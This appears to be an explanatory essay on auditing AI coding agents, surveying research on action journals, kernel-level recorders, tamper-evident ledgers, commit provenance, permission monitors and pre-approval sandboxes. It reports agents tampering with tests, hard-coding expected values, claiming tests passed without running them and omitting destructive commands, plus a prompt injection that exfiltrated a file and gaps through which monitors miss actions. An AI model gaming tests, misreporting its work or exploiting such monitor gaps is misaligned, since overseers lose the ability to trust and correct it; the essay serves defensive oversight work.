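Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a harness that refuses to run a command until the agent has declared a type and a reason. There are seven types:

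| Type | What the agent is doing | Expected effect on files |
|---|---|---|
| `collect-info` | Looking at something | None |
| `test-hypothesis` | Trying an experiment | None |
| `verify` | Repeating a known check on finished work | None |
| `setup` | Preparing the environment | Some |
| `change-state` | Making a lasting change that is part of the task | Some |
| `revert` | Undoing an earlier change | Only files that the agent changed earlier |
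| `cleanup` | Removing temporary files | Only deletes files that the agent created |

Each command then goes through these steps:

1. The harness checks that the type is on the list and that the reason has at least 20 characters. If not, it rejects the command and records the rejection.
2. It calculates a hash of every file in the workspace, runs the command without network access, and calculates the hashes again.
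3. It saves the command's full output and a diff of any file whose hash changed.
4. A fixed program compares the declared type with the changes. If a command with a read-only type changed a file, the program records a contradiction. It separately flags any change to files that the operator has protected, such as tests.
5. The harness writes the claim, the effects and the findings to a journal outside the workspace, which the agent's commands can't reach.

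Suppose an agent runs a command that disables one line of a test file, and declares the command's type as `test-hypothesis`. Commands of that type should not change any files, but the test file's hash changed. The declaration is therefore false, although the agent may have meant to restore the line afterwards.

### Cheating that the agents admitted

The researchers tested the journal on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. An agent can pass only by cheating, so the right response is to report the faulty test. The models Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3 completed 400 runs and cheated in 49. They tampered with the tests in 16 of those runs and tailored their code to the faulty test in the other 33.

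| | Qwen | Mistral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| The agent's reason admitted it | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| The effects contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The journal exposed cheating in 44 of the 49 runs (90%), and in all 44 the agents had admitted it in their own reasons. One agent wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The three runs where types and effects contradicted each other were among the 44, so comparing the two didn't expose any cheating that the agents hadn't already admitted.

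The 90% therefore mostly measures how candid these two models were. If they had cheated in the same way but given bland reasons, the contradictions would have exposed only 3 of the 49 runs, or 6%. The experiment also gave the agents no particular motive to hide anything, and it didn't compare the journal with an ordinary transcript, where the agents might have been equally open.

Contradictions were rare partly because agents usually edit files with a dedicated editing tool rather than shell commands. Agents are asked to give a reason for these edits, but EPISTEME assigns the type, so they cannot declare a false one. The agents made 1,989 edits with the tool and declared 98 shell commands as `change-state`. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest requiring a declared type for file edits too. This could catch an edit disguised as a check, but not a hard-coded answer, because an agent can accurately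 declare that edit as `change-state`.

The flag on protected files depends much less on the agent being candid. If the operator protects the tests, the flag marks every run in which the agent changed them, whatever reason it gave. That would include three of the five runs that the journal didn't expose. In one of these, the agent's reason was "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." This was probably true, and in an ordinary project the edit might have been a legitimate repair, so a person would still have to review it. To check for code tailored to a faulty test, a reviewer could run the function on inputs that the tests don't contain.

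Comparing files before and after a command also misses any action that leaves the files unchanged. EPISTEME avoids part of this problem by cutting off the network. On a machine with network access, the invoice change could upload customer records without altering any file in the workspace.

### Recording from outside the agent

An upload leaves traces in the operating system because a program has to go through the kernel, the core of the system, to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records these events using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The method works whether the agent uses an editing tool, a shell command or a script it has just written.

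AgentSight also records the messages between the agent and its model, capturing them as readable text inside the encryption software. It links these messages to the system's activity using three clues: which process started which, which events closely followed a response from the model, and which file names or commands from the response reappeared in the activity. A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the task.

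Recording added 3.4% to the time an agent took to explore a project, 4.9% to the time it took to write code and 0.4% to the time it took to compile a project. These figures are rough because the researchers ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without it. The 4.9% increase was about one second, which could easily come from ordinary variation in the model's response time.

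There is much less evidence about how well AgentSight detects harmful actions. In one test, a web page contained hidden instructions that made the agent send a system file to an outside server, supposedly as part of building a program. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model correctly flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. The paper describes a few cases like this but doesn't measure how often AgentSight misses an attack or raises a false alarm.

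The recorder runs on the same computer as the agent, so an agent with administrator rights might be able to interfere with it. An operator can reduce this risk by withholding those rights and copying the records to another machine as they arrive. The operator also has to protect the records because they contain the full text of the agent's conversations.

### Soei's ledger

That text can include secrets. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 sessions of one developer working with GitHub Copilot and found strings that looked like passwords or keys in 1,326 log records. Their prototype converts such logs into a smaller ledger that leaves out prompts, commands and file contents. A search of the ledger for the same patterns found no matches.

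The ledger links its entries so that an auditor can detect later changes. Each entry *e* gets a hash *h*, which the program calculates from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Suppose the first entry records an edit, the second a failed edit and the third a task marked "completed". If someone changes "failed" to "successful" in the second entry, the stored hashes no longer match the contents. Khan and Kumar K S changed one entry in the middle of their ledger, and the verification program detected the change.

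The ledger held 42,398 events in 15.2 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the original logs, and a laptop verified it in about a third of a second. Anyone who can rewrite the whole ledger can also recalculate all the hashes, so the operator needs to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach. The chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Soei reads logs that the agent's software has already written, so it wouldn't detect outputs that an agent had falsified earlier, as in the OpenAI incident.

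Khan and Kumar K S used the ledger to look for evidence behind claims of finished work. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one developer message to the next. They estimate that in 23.4% of the 893 episodes with code edits, no check followed the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7%). Agents marked 322 tasks as completed after making edits, and for 186 of these (57.8%) no check took place between the edit and the claim.

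These rates describe one developer and one product. They could be too high, because the developer may have tested some of the code by hand, or too low, because the prototype records that a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as evidence. An audit log should store the result of each check and each edit. In this collection, 40 of 3,548 requested edits never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as real changes.

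Leaving out the commands and file contents protects secrets but makes the ledger less useful in an investigation. An auditor could learn that a file changed and that a check followed, but not what the change or the check did. One compromise is to keep a full journal for a short time, with tight limits on who can read it, and keep the ledger for longer.

### What signatures and build records prove

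According to GitHub, the signature on a commit by Copilot's agent shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. The signature also protects the commit message from tampering, but it doesn't show whether the message is true.

A valid signature doesn't always show that the named author approved the change either. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes cases where one person signs a commit that names someone else as the author. If that author has turned on vigilant mode, a stricter setting, GitHub marks the commit "Partially verified" because the signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent.

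*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of software came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, includes standards for signed provenance, which identifies the system that built a package and the source code it used. In one of its examples, an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that didn't come from the expected source code. Provenance would have let users detect this. It might also have helped with xz, where the altered build script was in the release archive but not in the repository.

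According to SLSA, provenance doesn't show whether developers followed secure coding practices, and it doesn't protect against a producer who deliberately publishes malicious software. If an agent with permission to commit adds a harmful function and the usual system builds it, the provenance will still be correct.

A related system, in-toto, covers each step of the process. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each one and which files it should use or produce. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the command and the hashes of the files it used and produced. Anyone who receives the finished software can compare the records with the plan.

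The plan has to list every file a command might change, because the record leaves out changes to unlisted files (in-toto, *Getting started*). Torres-Arias and Cappos (2019), in *in-toto security self-assessment*, describe a "fake-check", in which someone who has obtained the signing key for a testing step forges the test results. The build server that runs the tests should therefore hold that key, not the agent whose work is being tested.

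For the change that corrects invoice dates and uploads customer records, all of these records could be valid:

| Record | What it would establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed commit | The agent made this commit, and nobody has altered it | Whether the commit message is true |
| Build provenance | The released program came from this commit | Whether the program uploads anything |
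| Signed test record | The build server ran the agreed tests on these files | Whether those tests would detect an upload |

### How often auto mode misses dangerous actions

A monitor that can block a command has to decide what the command is likely to do. The monitor behind Claude Code's auto mode does this without seeing the agent's explanations. Its error rates vary enormously between tests:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
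|---|---|---|
| Real work at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| The commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions that the monitor judged | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

The first three rows come from Anthropic. The last two come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested the agent on deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as a request to cancel "the stale jobs" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The researchers stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also tested the spring 2026 version of the monitor, which Anthropic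 has since changed.

Part of the high miss rate came from actions that never reached the monitor. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check, because people can review and undo them with version control. But some test projects contained files that controlled outside resources, such as a list of stored data. When the usual command for deleting that data was missing, the agent often edited the list instead. In all, 51 unsafe actions got through this way. Ji and colleagues found no sign that the agent was trying to evade the monitor. It was using the tool that was available. A record of effects would have shown the deletions whatever the agent intended.

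Anthropic has since given the monitor more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. After these changes, the miss rate on artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. The monitor gets this context without reading the agent's prose, so the agent has little chance to influence its wording.

### Running a command before approving it

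Sometimes the text of a command isn't enough to judge it. `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but what it deletes depends on instructions in the project, and those could include the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a tool called Caper that runs each command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the results:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
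2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records file changes, reads of sensitive files and attempts to connect to other computers.
3. It condenses this record into a short report. The reports were 99.4% smaller than the raw records.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request and approves or blocks the command.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

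The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an apparently ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so a monitor that read only those had no way to tell them apart. They also varied what the approving model received:

| What the model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
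| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model had predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Only the command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Using observed effects nearly eliminated the false alarms, but using predicted effects didn't reduce them. Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the twins, but 62.7% of its dangerous tasks ended in harm.

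Surprisingly, the model did best when it didn't see the conversation. This is some of the most direct evidence for reading effects before labels, but the gap between 1.0% and 7.8% is only seven tasks, and each task ran once. The harm in this test was also easy to recognise without knowing the request, because few tasks call for replacing a source file with a comment. If a user had asked the agent to delete old files, the model would have needed to see that request to judge the deletion.

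Caper added about half a second to each command it approved, not counting the time the model took to decide. The main drawback is that commands have to run without network access, since restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data that has already been sent out. A single run can also miss delayed behaviour, such as that of SUNBURST, which waited two weeks before acting. Wu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about Caper and tried to evade it.

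### An audit that starts with the effects

An audit can follow the same order, starting with records that the agent didn't write. Nobody has tested the full sequence below, although people have tried several of its steps separately. The earlier request to fix "the invoice bug", with the commit message "correct the date format on invoices", can serve as an example.

1. Check the records. Find out which system wrote them, whether the agent could have altered them or the software that produced them, and whether they cover the whole session. Verify any hashes and signatures.
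2. List the effects before reading any labels. Include the files that changed, the programs that ran, the sensitive files that they read and the connections that they made. Ordinary software can do much of this. In *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a collector that used no language model listed the changed files, compared them with those the task allowed, and ran tests that the agent had never seen. In the invoice example, the list would contain a changed file called `invoices.py`, a read of the customer records and a connection to an unknown server.
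3. Compare the effects with the user's request. The change to `invoices.py` fits, but fixing invoices doesn't obviously require the connection.
4. Read the code behind every effect that the request doesn't explain. Read any new code that didn't run during the session as well, because the records can't show what it would do. Then run the tests again on a clean copy.
5. Read the commit message, the comments and any reasons that the agent declared. Check them against the effects in both directions, as with a commit message and its diff. Here the date format did change, but no label mentions an upload.
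6. Compare the work report with the log of commands. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without running any, left out a destructive command, or edited files and then reported almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2 of 18, while most of the other agents never did.
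7. Look for the cause. The session record might show that the agent copied the upload from older code, or that it followed instructions planted in a web page. Keep the original labels with the finding.

A team could run the second step automatically on every session, along with simple versions of the first and sixth. People could then review sessions with an effect that the request doesn't explain, and a random sample of the others.
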